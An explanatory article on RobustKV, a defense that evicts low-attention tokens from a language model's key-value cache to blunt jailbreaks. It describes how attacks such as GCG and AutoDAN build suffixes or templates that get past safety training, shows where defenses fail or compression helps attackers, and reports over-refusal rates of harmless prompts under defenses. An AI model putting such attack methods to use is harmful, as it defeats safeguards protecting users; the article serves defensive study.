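# RobustKV: defending language models against jailbreaks by evicting key-value cache entries

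## Jailbreak prompts, attention and the key-value cache

RobustKV is a defense against jailbreaks, prompts written to make a safety-trained language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Tanqiu Jiang, Ting Wang and colleagues at Stony Brook University released it in 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. The defense deletes the prompt tokens that receive the least attention from the model's key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the model reads each time it produces another word. Jiang and colleagues propose that a successful jailbreak causes the harmful request to be among those tokens. Engineers had already developed both the cache and the practice of deleting from it to save time and memory.

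### Attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer of a transformer uses attention to move information between tokens. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the token's current vector by a matrix learned in training. The query works like a search term, the key like an index entry, and the value like the content filed under that entry. The layer compares the token's query with its own key and those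 of earlier tokens, while a mask blocks later ones. It then converts the comparisons into weights and outputs the weighted sum of the values. Each layer runs several of these comparisons in parallel, with different matrices, in units called heads.

The weights that matter most for the start of a reply belong to the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the first word of its answer from that position. If the prompt has n tokens, then in any one head the weight that the last token gives to token i is

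$$\alpha_{n,i} = \frac{\exp\left(q_n \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_n \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here q_n is the query of the last token, k_i is the key of token i, and d_k is the dimension of those vectors. The dot product is large when the query and key match well. Dividing by the square root of d_k keeps high-dimensional vectors from producing extreme values, which would make the model hard to train. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights add up to one. These last two steps are the softmax, and the result is the attention score of token i. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) uses this formula to study jailbreaks.

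Because the attention weights add up to one, adding a token lowers the weights of the other tokens if their scores stay the same. For example, if a three-token prompt has scaled dot products of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 3 gives that token a weight of 0.64 and lowers the first token's weight from 0.67 to 0.24, even though the first token still matches the query equally well. Extra text can therefore reduce the attention on a request, whether or not the text is adversarial.

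Each attention head in each layer also computes its own weight for a token. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model often used in jailbreak research, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so there are 1,024 weights from the last token to each earlier one. Giving each token a single importance score requires choosing how to combine these weights.

### Why models keep a cache

*H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) divides answering into two phases. In the prompt phase, the model reads the whole input and computes keys and values for all of it. In the generation phase, it adds one token at a time, and each new token requires the keys and values of everything before it. Because the mask prevents later text from affecting earlier positions, these keys and values never change once computed, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them at every step. It discards old queries because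 it doesn't use them again.

The key-value cache stores a key and a value for every token in every layer, so its memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of conversations the machine handles at once. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 30-billion-parameter model serving 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, whose cache takes up 180 gigabytes, or roughly 1.4 megabytes per token. A larger cache also slows generation, because the model compares each new token with all the stored keys. In *SnapKV*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a model on two 16,000-token inputs at once and measured more than 100 milliseconds per generated token with the full cache, compared with less than 40 with a compressed one.

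### Eviction

The most direct way to shrink the cache is eviction, which deletes some tokens' entries so that later tokens can no longer attend to them. The evicted tokens should be ones whose removal has little effect on the model's output.

H2O, short for Heavy-Hitter Oracle, chooses which cache entries to keep by cumulative attention. Zhang and colleagues found that in OPT, an open model, over 95% of the attention weights in almost every layer were negligible, meaning below one percent of the largest weight in their row. A small group of tokens, the heavy hitters, received most of the attention over time, and masking them severely reduced the model's accuracy. H2O therefore sets a fixed budget of cache entries and keeps a mix of heavy hitters and recent tokens. Once the budget is full, each new token replaces an older one with a low running total of attention. In their tests, this rule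 did about as well as an ideal one that also counted the attention each token would receive in the future, which can't be known at that point.

Li and colleagues objected that H2O trims the cache during generation and neglects the prompt, which in practice is often far longer than the reply. Their own method, SnapKV, compresses the prompt once, just after the model has read it. It proceeds as follows:

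1. Set aside the last stretch of the prompt as an observation window. In one test the window was 16 tokens long.
2. For each attention head, add up the attention that the tokens in the window give to every earlier position.
3. Smooth the totals across neighboring positions, so that a high-scoring token brings its surroundings with it. Without this step, Li and colleagues warn, a model might retrieve the country code of a phone number and make up the rest.
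4. Keep the top-scoring positions for that head, plus the whole window, and delete the remainder.

Li and colleagues found that the positions the last window of the prompt attended to overlapped heavily with those the model used while generating, and that this overlap persisted throughout the reply. The method works because the end of the prompt therefore helps predict which positions the model will use. They also found that different instructions about the same document led to different selections. Positions are selected separately for each attention head, so a token's entry can be kept for one head and evicted for another.

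Two other kinds of compression retain more information than eviction does. Merging combines the entries of several tokens into one. This shortens the cache but can blur what was specific to each token, as *Gossamer* (2026) notes. Quantization keeps every token but stores its numbers at lower precision, which loses some accuracy.

Eviction alone is irreversible, so its results depend on how well it measures each token's importance. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) points out that if the measure is wrong, the output degrades and the lost tokens cannot be recovered. Attention is a useful but incomplete measure. *SelKV* (2026) describes VATP, a later refinement of H2O, which assumes that a token's contribution depends on its attention weight multiplied by the size of its value vector. A token with little attention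 but a large value vector may therefore still contribute substantially.

Eviction also does not erase every trace of a token. By the time SnapKV selects which entries to keep, the model has already processed the full prompt, and the vectors of later tokens have absorbed information from earlier ones through the layers. Eviction stops the model from attending to a token directly, but the information that later tokens have already absorbed from it remains.

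### The harmful query and its wrapper

A jailbreak prompt consists of a harmful query, which states what the attacker wants, and a wrapper, which is all the text around the query, such as a story, a template or a string of odd tokens. Hu and colleagues sort attacks by whether the wrapper comes before the harmful query, after it, or on both sides. For example, attacks that open with a long series of sample conversations put the wrapper before the query.

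Tests of defenses rely mostly on two attacks from 2023. The first, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It leaves the harmful query unchanged and appends a suffix, which a search program builds token by token. The program tries to raise the probability that the model starts its reply by agreeing to the request, since a model that starts that way tends to continue. In each round, the program uses the model's gradients to estimate how replacing a token would change that probability, shortlists replacements, tests a batch of them and keeps the best. One suffix optimized on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new ones against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes built on open models also worked on the commercial models of the time, but their success varied widely. With several suffixes to try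 per request, Zou and colleagues succeeded on 86.6% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 2.1% with Claude 2.

GCG suffixes usually read as gibberish, so a filter can easily catch them by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model, and rejecting text that scores too high. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed *AutoDAN* to get past such filters. It starts from a handwritten role-play prompt and has a language model rephrase it into a population of variants. In each round, it scores the variants much as GCG does, keeps the best ones, recombines sentences from the others, and swaps in words that have done well elsewhere. The result is a readable template around the harmful query. On Vicuna-7B, another small open model, a perplexity filter cut GCG's success rate from 97% to 39% and left AutoDAN's at 98%.

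GCG and AutoDAN remain standard tests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) includes them among eight attacks, and *CRaFT* (2026) uses AutoDAN as a baseline. Both attacks are mostly tested on small open-weight models, partly because GCG needs access to gradients. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their results on three such models may not carry over to deployed systems.

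GCG and AutoDAN are useful to compare when studying a defense that works through attention, because GCG adds a short string of nonsense after the request, while AutoDAN embeds the request in ordinary prose.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure both attacks and defenses by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of jailbreak attempts judged to have worked. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Many studies count a request as broken if any one of several tries succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, under this rule, an attack with a 1% chance of success per try reaches about 60% after 90 independent tries.

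The choice of judge matters even more. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and accepted that deciding this might take human judgment. Two automatic substitutes are now common. Refusal-keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock phrases of apology or refusal. The other method uses a second language model to grade whether the reply answers the request.

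Keyword matching is still used because it is free and instant. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies a list of 30 phrases to about 215,000 replies and uses the result as its primary metric, alongside a model judge. But keyword matching doesn't check whether a reply is relevant to the request. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) give the example of a model that was asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents to keep detergent out of reach. A matcher that looks for refusals at the start of a reply scored this as a jailbreak because the warning contained no stock refusal.

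Such errors are frequent. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, compared judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 prompts and replies. Keyword matching agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time and flagged 64.2% of the harmless cases as successes. GPT-4 as a judge agreed 90.3% of the time, with 10.0% false alarms. The most lopsided case in the study by Nguyen and colleagues was an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic: 96.0% success by keywords, 2.7% by a model judge. When they read the selected replies from Vicuna, 31 of 50 had merely translated the request back into English. The gap is smaller for GCG and AutoDAN but still large enough to change one's view of a defense:

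| Attack and target (50 requests each) | ASR by refusal keywords | ASR by model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, Llama 2-7B | 34% | 18% |
| GCG, Vicuna-7B | 90% | 34% |
| GCG, Qwen3-8B | 74% | 28% |
| AutoDAN, Llama 2-7B | 4% | 0% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna-7B | 100% | 64% |
| AutoDAN, Qwen3-8B | 86% | 46% |

Reported success rates also depend on which model judges the responses. When Davis and colleagues changed the judge model but kept its instructions fixed, the reported success rate of one attack derived from GCG ranged from 6% to 88%. Studies also set different thresholds for success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partial successes as successes, whereas Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, accept only a grade of ten out of ten.

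Ma and colleagues, who study jailbreaks on models with compressed caches, stopped using keyword matching because compression produced so many false positives. Eviction in particular could plausibly cause them, because a model that has lost the harmful query from its cache may have nothing to refuse and may ramble about the jailbreak text around it instead. A keyword judge would count that harmless reply as a successful attack and make an eviction-based defense look worse than it is. A judge that counts only replies with a perfect grade as successful attacks makes the defense look better than it is, because it treats harmful but incomplete replies as blocked attacks.

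## How RobustKV works and what its authors reported

In their conference slides for *RobustKV*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues describe two existing kinds of defense. One is a handwritten safety instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that an operator places ahead of the user's message. It is easy to add and barely reduces performance, but attackers can override it with their own instructions, and it gives the model more text to process. The other kind alters the prompt and repeatedly checks whether the result is safe. It can offer a guarantee, but it makes answers much slower and noticeably worse. Jiang and colleagues wanted a defense that lowered the attack success rate, left ordinary use intact and added almost no overhead.

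Their central observation is that a wrapper must attract enough attention to get past the model's safeguards, and that this "inevitably" lowers the importance of the harmful query. The query's share of attention does fall, because the weights in each head add up to one. But RobustKV depends on rank, and adding text does not by itself reorder the tokens already there. In the earlier three-token example, the added token lowered the first token's weight, yet the first token still ranked above the second and third. A harmful query falls to the lowest ranks only if most of the wrapper's tokens individually receive more attention than the query's tokens do. This has to be measured, because the arithmetic of attention does not guarantee it.

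### The procedure

Jiang and colleagues present H2O as the background to their method, but they evict for nearly the opposite reason. H2O deletes low-attention tokens because they probably matter little to the answer. RobustKV deletes them because, in a jailbreak, they may be the most important words in the prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the attention score of every token on every head in every layer.
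2. Combine each token's scores and rank all the tokens in a single list.
3. Evict the bottom 20% of that list from the cache.
4. Generate the reply from the entries that remain.

For the second step, Jiang and colleagues specify only that the ranking uses "overall statistics". The simplest statistic of that kind is an average. For a model with L layers of H heads, token i would then have the score

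$$S_i = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

where α is the attention score of token i in one head of one layer.

Ranking whole tokens gives different results from SnapKV, which chooses separately for each head. Suppose a model had four heads, each with room for only one of two tokens. Token A receives a weight of 0.20 from one head and nothing from the other three, for an average of 0.05. Token B receives 0.03 from every head. SnapKV's approach would keep A in one head and B in the other three, so the model could still use both. A single ranking by average would keep A and delete B in all four heads.

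In their slides, the RobustKV authors describe one ranking of tokens from the combined scores. Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, describe RobustKV as evicting the lowest-ranked tokens "at every attention head", which could mean a separate choice for each head.

The difference matters for security because a harmful query that remains in even a few heads can still influence the reply. According to Ni and Lao, the RobustKV paper found that SnapKV at typical settings barely changed the success of GCG and AutoDAN. This may depend on the settings, because Ma and colleagues later measured a clear drop in GCG's success on Llama 2 when SnapKV kept very few tokens.

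What happens between eviction and generation is less clear. If RobustKV only deletes cache entries, later tokens still carry traces of the evicted ones. But Jiang and Pan (2025), a separate team, describe RobustKV in *MetaDefense* as a two-stage process that first ranks the tokens and then recomputes the cache after eviction. If that means running the shortened prompt through the model again, the effect is the same as removing the evicted words before the model processes the prompt. Recomputing would make the defense more thorough, but it would require processing most of the prompt twice.

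None of the four steps checks whether a prompt is harmful. RobustKV removes a fifth of every prompt, including those of ordinary users.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a prompt has 50 tokens, counting each word as one token. Ten are the harmful query, "Explain how to pick the lock on a neighbor's door", and the other 40 are a role-play story surrounding it. RobustKV evicts the ten lowest-ranked tokens. The table compares two possible rankings, also invented.

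| | 8 of the 10 evicted tokens are from the query | 2 of the 10 evicted tokens are from the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query tokens left | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrapper tokens left | 38 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Query's share of the remaining prompt | 5% | 20% |

In the first case, the surviving query words might be "how" and "door". The model then has an almost complete story and no recognizable request, so it will probably continue the story. In the second case, the evicted words might be "the" and "a", which leaves the request clear. Deleting ten tokens at random would also remove two query tokens on average, so the attention ranking does no better than random deletion here.

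The attack can still fail in the second case, because the wrapper has lost eight tokens. If the wrapper no longer works, the model receives a plain harmful request and may refuse it. GCG suffixes are especially fragile. A drop in the attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that RobustKV evicted the harmful query. Checking that requires a list of the evicted tokens.

The number of evicted query tokens is also only a rough guide to the outcome, because it matters which tokens are evicted. The model may still infer the request in the first case if the two remaining words are "pick" and "lock", and it may fail to infer the request in the second case if those are the two evicted words.

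How much of a harmful request RobustKV can remove depends on the length of the jailbreak text around it. RobustKV evicts 20% of the prompt's tokens. If a 15-token request is followed by a 20-token suffix, that is seven tokens, so more than half of the request survives even if every evicted token comes from it. If the same request sits inside a 300-token prompt, RobustKV evicts 60 tokens, at least 45 of them from the surrounding text. By this arithmetic, the theory fits AutoDAN's long templates better than GCG's short suffixes.

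### Why the expected result is an off-topic answer

Jiang and colleagues expect that eviction will ideally shift the response from a harmful topic to a harmless one. They do not promise that the model will refuse, because a model that has lost the harmful request answers the jailbreak text around it instead.

The effect of partial eviction is harder to predict. Ni and Lao describe two side effects of heavy cache compression that could also occur here. In the first, too little of the harmful query remains to trigger a refusal, but enough remains for the model to answer, so it complies with a request it would otherwise have rejected. In the second, the specific content disappears while generic words associated with harm remain, and the model gives a stock refusal or a list of mental-health resources. The compressor Ni and Lao studied keeps far fewer tokens than RobustKV, which keeps 80% of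 the prompt, so both effects may be rarer with RobustKV, but the first could still turn a blocked attack into a successful one.

### The authors' tests and conclusions

Jiang and colleagues asked whether RobustKV reduces the success rate of major jailbreak attacks and whether it preserves the model's performance on harmless tasks. In their conclusions, they name two attacks, GCG and AutoDAN.

For short harmless tasks, RobustKV's authors used AlpacaEval and VicunaEval, two collections of general instructions. A language model compared each response with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the score was the share of comparisons won. The authors compared RobustKV on these tasks with two other jailbreak defenses, SmoothLLM and GoalPriority. For long harmless tasks, they used LongBench, a set of exercises on long documents, and compared RobustKV with methods that evict cache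 entries to save memory.

Jiang and colleagues drew these conclusions:

- GCG and AutoDAN attract attention to their own text and reduce the model's attention to the harmful goal.
- RobustKV effectively evicts the harmful tokens.
- It preserves performance on both short and long tasks.
- It does not increase inference time, the time the model takes to answer, and may even reduce it slightly.

The RobustKV paper's success rates are not given here because the text of the slides contains no result figures and the paper could not be consulted.

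The design of the tests on harmless prompts affects how strongly they support the third conclusion. Text-davinci-003 is a weak baseline by current standards, and a somewhat degraded answer can still beat it. The LongBench comparison is fair only if the methods keep similar amounts of the prompt. RobustKV keeps 80%, but compressors often keep much less, and Ni and Lao tested one at 25%. A method that discards 20% of a document should outperform one that discards 75%, however it chooses the tokens.

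RobustKV also has a different purpose from those compressors. Ni and Lao note that its authors report no memory savings and that nobody has shown whether the defense still works when the cache is also aggressively compressed.

### SmoothLLM and GoalPriority

Jiang and colleagues wanted to improve on two approaches, represented by the rival defenses SmoothLLM and GoalPriority. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them and takes the majority result. The changes tend to break a GCG suffix, which works only if nearly every character is right. GoalPriority uses a system prompt that tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness.

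*SmoothLLM* (2023) reports that its defense cut the success rate of GCG, the attack the defense was built for, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both.

Newer tests are less favorable. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, compared 16 defenses in a common setup. RobustKV was not among them, but SmoothLLM and GoalPriority were. They ran nine attacks on 50 harmful requests, using a language model and manual checks to judge the replies. They measured refusals and usefulness on 250 harmless prompts. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, were:

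| | No defense | SmoothLLM | GoalPriority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, AutoDAN | 76% | 48% | 10% |
| ASR, GCG | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| ASR, average of nine attacks | 34.0% | 20.0% | 6.2% |
| Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | 8.0% | 10.0% | 17.6% |
| Usefulness score | 76.0% | 66.6% | 63.2% |
| Time to produce the final response | 4.3 s | 49.7 s | 5.1 s |

GCG failed even against the undefended model, so it could not test either defense. AutoDAN remained a serious threat under SmoothLLM, which stopped only about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. GoalPriority stopped far more, but it made the model refuse more than twice as many harmless prompts.

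Being faster than SmoothLLM is a modest achievement for RobustKV, because SmoothLLM took more than eleven times as long as the undefended model. GoalPriority is harder to beat, since it added less than a second per response and blocked most attacks. To improve on it, RobustKV would need to match its protection while refusing fewer harmless requests or giving more useful answers. A comparison would have to measure the quality of answers as well as the refusal rate, because a defense that rarely refuses can still give off-topic replies.

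The ranking of the two rival defenses also varies by model. On Qwen3.5-4B, a newer and smaller model, Mia and colleagues found that GoalPriority was more useful than the other defense (69.6% against 60.1%) and refused fewer harmless prompts (7.2% against 10.0%). Jiang and colleagues' comparison with these defenses may therefore not hold for models they didn't test.

### Measured costs in time and accuracy

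Jiang and Pan independently tested the claims about speed and usefulness. They added RobustKV to two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one already protected by the training-based defense RepNoise and the other by Vaccine, also training-based. They measured the time per query and the accuracy on AGNews, a harmless task in which the model sorts news articles by topic.

| | Without RobustKV | With RobustKV |
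|---|---|---|
| Time per query, RepNoise | 4.64 s | 4.99 s |
| Time per query, Vaccine | 4.59 s | 4.91 s |
| AGNews accuracy, RepNoise | 85.3–87.1% | 84.5–85.7% |
| AGNews accuracy, Vaccine | 85.7–86.7% | 85.4–86.0% |

RobustKV made the model about 7% slower in both cases, which contradicts the claim that it adds no inference time. A second pass over the prompt would explain some of the delay. Eviction saves a little time on each new token, but less when the prompt is short. Changes in reply length could also have affected the result, but Jiang and Pan do not report those lengths. Memory use stayed at 26.3 gigabytes.

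The accuracy ranges cover four versions of each model, which Jiang and Pan had fine-tuned with different attack templates. Accuracy fell in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points, and by 0.9 on average. They ran each experiment only once, so the smallest differences could be chance, but the consistent drop suggests that RobustKV does reduce accuracy. They attribute the drop to losing words that receive little attention but affect the meaning, such as modifiers and function words. News sorting is probably an easy test, because an article usually contains many clues to its topic. Losing a word would do more harm in an instruction that depends on a single "not" or "except".

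Jiang and Pan describe their own defense, MetaDefense, as about ten times faster than the combinations that include RobustKV. MetaDefense took 0.41 seconds per query, but the RepNoise and Vaccine models already took more than 4.5 seconds without RobustKV, so RobustKV accounts for very little of the gap. MetaDefense gains most of its speed by stopping early when it detects a harmful query. In a separate test on harmless math problems, it took 3.67 seconds per query, compared with 3.52 for a model with no defense.

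## Independent evidence on whether jailbreaks hide the request from attention

RobustKV depends on the claims that a successful jailbreak lowers the attention a model gives to the harmful query, and that evicting low-attention tokens therefore stops the jailbreak. Several teams have published evidence on these claims, though none of the experiments below ran RobustKV. The evidence that attention falls is fairly good, but the evidence on eviction is mixed, and in one study compressing the cache made a jailbreak more successful.

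### How far attention falls

Hu and colleagues ran GCG on 100 requests from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests released with that attack. They attacked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using suffixes of 60 tokens and 2,000 rounds of search. To track attention, they defined an attention rate for each head in each layer:

$$r^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{\sum_{i \in Q} \alpha_{n,i}^{(\ell,h)} \text{ with the wrapper}}{\sum_{i \in Q} \alpha_{n,i}^{(\ell,h)} \text{ without the wrapper}}$$

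Q is the set of tokens in the harmful query, and α is the attention weight from the last token of the prompt to token i. If a head's total weight on the query is 0.40 when the query stands alone and 0.12 when it is inside a jailbreak, the rate is 0.12/0.40 = 0.3.

On Gemma2-9B, the median rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The starting value is below one because 60 extra tokens of any kind take some attention away. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so the later fall must come from the tokens GCG selected. The rate also dropped on Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Hu and colleagues call this drop attention slipping.

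GCG suits this measurement because it starts with a failing suffix and improves it step by step. Other attacks don't produce such a series of prompts, so Hu and colleagues created one by degrading finished prompts. They took prompts from GCG, AutoDAN and a many-shot attack, which places sample conversations before the query, and replaced 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or 0% of the wrapper's tokens, chosen at random, with the letter "x". For all three attacks, the attack success rate rose and the attention rate fell as fewer tokens were replaced.

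The test shows that attention slipping accompanies success across quite different attacks, but not that it causes the success. Restoring the wrapper changes many things besides attention, including how persuasive the prompt is, and a row of x's draws unusually little attention away from the request.

There is stronger causal evidence for GCG. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) took 1,000 successful jailbreaks, mainly on the small model Gemma2-2B. They blocked the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply from attending to the suffix. The attacks then consistently failed, and the model refused.

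They also measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the last of those tokens, using a score that accounts for the value vectors as well as the attention weights. The GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, and the harmful query's contribution nearly vanished from the early layers onward.

Two details complicate matters for RobustKV. First, the blocking experiment removed only the suffix's influence and left the harmful query fully visible, so a defense can stop GCG without touching the query. Second, the query's near-disappearance was rare outside GCG, and even a handwritten suffix ordering the model to comply did not produce it to the same degree. The best evidence for a hidden request therefore comes from GCG, whose suffix is so short that a 20% eviction budget removes only a few tokens.

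### What the model still registers

"Hidden" is also too strong a description of what happens inside the model. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They started with about 10,000 attack prompts and kept only those where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version, which left 378 pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. They then measured how strongly each attention head's output pointed along the refusal direction, which is the direction in the model's internal vectors associated with refusing.

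Successful attacks suppressed some heads, mostly in early layers. Other heads, in the middle layers, kept signaling harm, even more strongly than they did for the plain request, but the model still answered. Yin and colleagues traced the suppression to the wrapper's tokens, which is consistent with the wrapper interfering with safety mechanisms. But they measured the heads' outputs, which don't show where the query's tokens would rank by attention.

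The attention rate doesn't show which tokens RobustKV would evict, because it is a total for the whole query, while RobustKV ranks individual tokens. Suppose a 60-token suffix contains five tokens that receive most of the attention and 55 that receive almost none. The query's attention rate would be low, but RobustKV would evict mostly suffix tokens, because those 55 rank below the query's tokens.

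Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, may add another difficulty. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that successful jailbreaks drew less attention to harmful words in the prompt but more to harmful words in the model's own reasoning.

### Sharpening attention instead of evicting tokens

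Hu and colleagues drew a different practical conclusion from their findings than the RobustKV team did. They first examined two existing defenses, SmoothLLM and their own earlier Token Highlighter, which weakens the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak. Strengthening either defense lowered the attack success rate and raised the attention rate. Both defenses seemed to work by returning attention to the harmful query, whereas RobustKV tries to remove the query completely.

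Their new defense, attention sharpening, divides the scaled dot products by a temperature T below one before the softmax, which makes large attention weights larger and small ones smaller. It keeps the total attention on the prompt unchanged. They suggest this could stop a jailbreak in two ways. Attention may concentrate on the harmful query, so that the model detects the request and refuses, or on the wrapper, so that the model loses track of the request and writes something harmless. Only the second resembles how RobustKV works.

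A small calculation shows how the same operation can do either. Take four tokens with scaled dot products of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and set T to 0.5:

| Scaled dot product | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Sharpening never changes the order of tokens within a head, so it can only restore attention to a query token that already ranks near the top. It restores focus on the request if the top token belongs to the query, but halves the query's weight if the top token belongs to the wrapper and the next one to the query.

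Hu and colleagues tested the defense on jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against the undefended models. On average, 51% still worked, ranging from 28% on Gemma2-9B to 75% on Mistral-7B. The models' average win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 83.2% to 80.7%. These figures don't distinguish between the two explanations. It would have helped to count refusals and off-topic answers among the blocked attacks, since a refusal suggests that the request influenced the response and an off-topic answer suggests that it didn't.

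### When eviction blocks a jailbreak

The closest thing to an outside test of the eviction claim comes from Ma and colleagues, who ran jailbreaks against models with compressed caches. They used 50 AdvBench requests and four models of about 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini applying their ten-out-of-ten standard. They tested SnapKV on several kinds of attack:

| Attack and amount of cache kept by SnapKV | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
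|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, full cache | 54% | 86% | not reported | not reported |
| GCG, 32 tokens | 16% | 76% | not reported | not reported |
| GCG, 128 tokens | 32% | 80% | not reported | not reported |
| ReNeLLM, full cache | 27% | 82% | 90% | 78% |
| ReNeLLM, 32 tokens | 0% | 32% | 30% | 24% |
| ReNeLLM, 128 tokens | 6% | 86% | 84% | 82% |
| Caesar cipher, full cache | 42% | 82% | 54% | 92% |
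| Caesar cipher, 10% of tokens | 40% | 10% | 22% | 22% |
| Caesar cipher, 50% of tokens | 50% | 70% | 32% | 78% |
| In-context attack, full cache | 0% | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| In-context attack, 128 tokens | 0% | 50% | 84% | 2% |

ReNeLLM rewrites the request and nests it in another task, such as completing a piece of code. The Caesar cipher disguises the request by shifting its letters along the alphabet. The in-context attack shows the model examples of harmful questions with compliant answers.

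SnapKV cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 54% to between 16% and 32%. On Vicuna, the rate fell only from 86% to between 76% and 80%, a difference of three to five requests out of 50, which could be chance. System prompts may explain part of the contrast, because Ma and colleagues gave Llama 2 a system prompt of about 75 words and Vicuna one of 23. A full GCG prompt for Vicuna is probably shorter than 128 tokens, in which case SnapKV evicted nothing at the largest budget. The 32-token budget is the better test, and GCG still succeeded about three-quarters of the time at that budget.

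The ReNeLLM results show that the protection depends heavily on extreme compression. The attack's success rate fell sharply on every model when 32 tokens were left, but with 128 left it was roughly back to normal on all but Llama 2. A model that has lost most of its prompt may fail to answer any request properly, harmful or not, and if only a score of ten out of ten counts as a successful attack, each poor answer will be recorded as a blocked one.

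SnapKV did nothing to stop the in-context attack on Mistral, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the theory. Hu and colleagues found that attention to the harmful request fell under many-shot prompts, which work in much the same way, and Mistral-7B was among their models. SnapKV probably failed because it always keeps its observation window at the end of the prompt, where this attack puts the harmful query. The RobustKV slides describe no such window, so RobustKV might do better against this attack.

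### Two explanations for the drop

Ma and colleagues propose two causes for what they call accidental robustness. One, which they name malicious semantic eviction, is essentially the RobustKV theory that the attack causes its own request to be evicted.

Their evidence for it is suggestive. They show an example of attention moving from a request to a GCG suffix, and a two-dimensional plot of Llama 2's internal states in which harmful queries are mixed with harmless ones under SnapKV but separate from them with a full cache. They don't list which tokens SnapKV evicted. One of their cases is also evidence against it. A GCG suffix that should have worked failed under SnapKV, and the model apologized and refused. A model that had lost the harmful query would have little to refuse, so it is more likely that the request stayed in the cache and the suffix stopped working.

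Their other explanation, gradient mismatch, accounts for that case better. GCG searches for a suffix by following the gradients of a model with a full cache. In the example, the search succeeded by its own measure, making the desired opening more probable and lowering the loss from about 2.4 to about 0.6. But the model that received the suffix had a compressed cache. Eviction is all or nothing, so a tiny change in score can remove a token near the cutoff, and gradients computed on the full model don't reflect such jumps.

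Results for quantization support this reading. Quantization evicts nothing, so the harmful query stays in the cache. Even so, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 54% to 44% at eight bits and 36% at four. On Vicuna, four-bit storage lowered it from 86% to 68%, a larger drop than SnapKV produced at any budget. Something other than losing the query must explain these drops, and it presumably contributed to the drops under SnapKV too.

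Part of the measured protection may come from testing attacks built for the original model on a compressed one. Ma and colleagues did not optimize GCG against the compressed models, so we can't tell from their figures how much protection would remain if an attacker did. The same doubt would apply to a RobustKV test that reused suffixes built on an undefended model.

### When compression helps the attacker

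Ni and Lao report the opposite effect. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with and without a compressor called FastKV, against AdvPrompter, an attack that trains one language model to write fluent adversarial text for use against another. FastKV runs every token through the model's lower layers. At a chosen middle layer, it ranks the tokens by attention and passes only a fraction of them, here 25%, to the layers above.

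FastKV raised the average success rate over ten random seeds from 0.440 to 0.506 when Llama itself was the attacking model, and from 0.299 to 0.632 when the attack came from a different model, Mistral-NeMo. In the Mistral-NeMo case, the results with and without FastKV barely overlapped.

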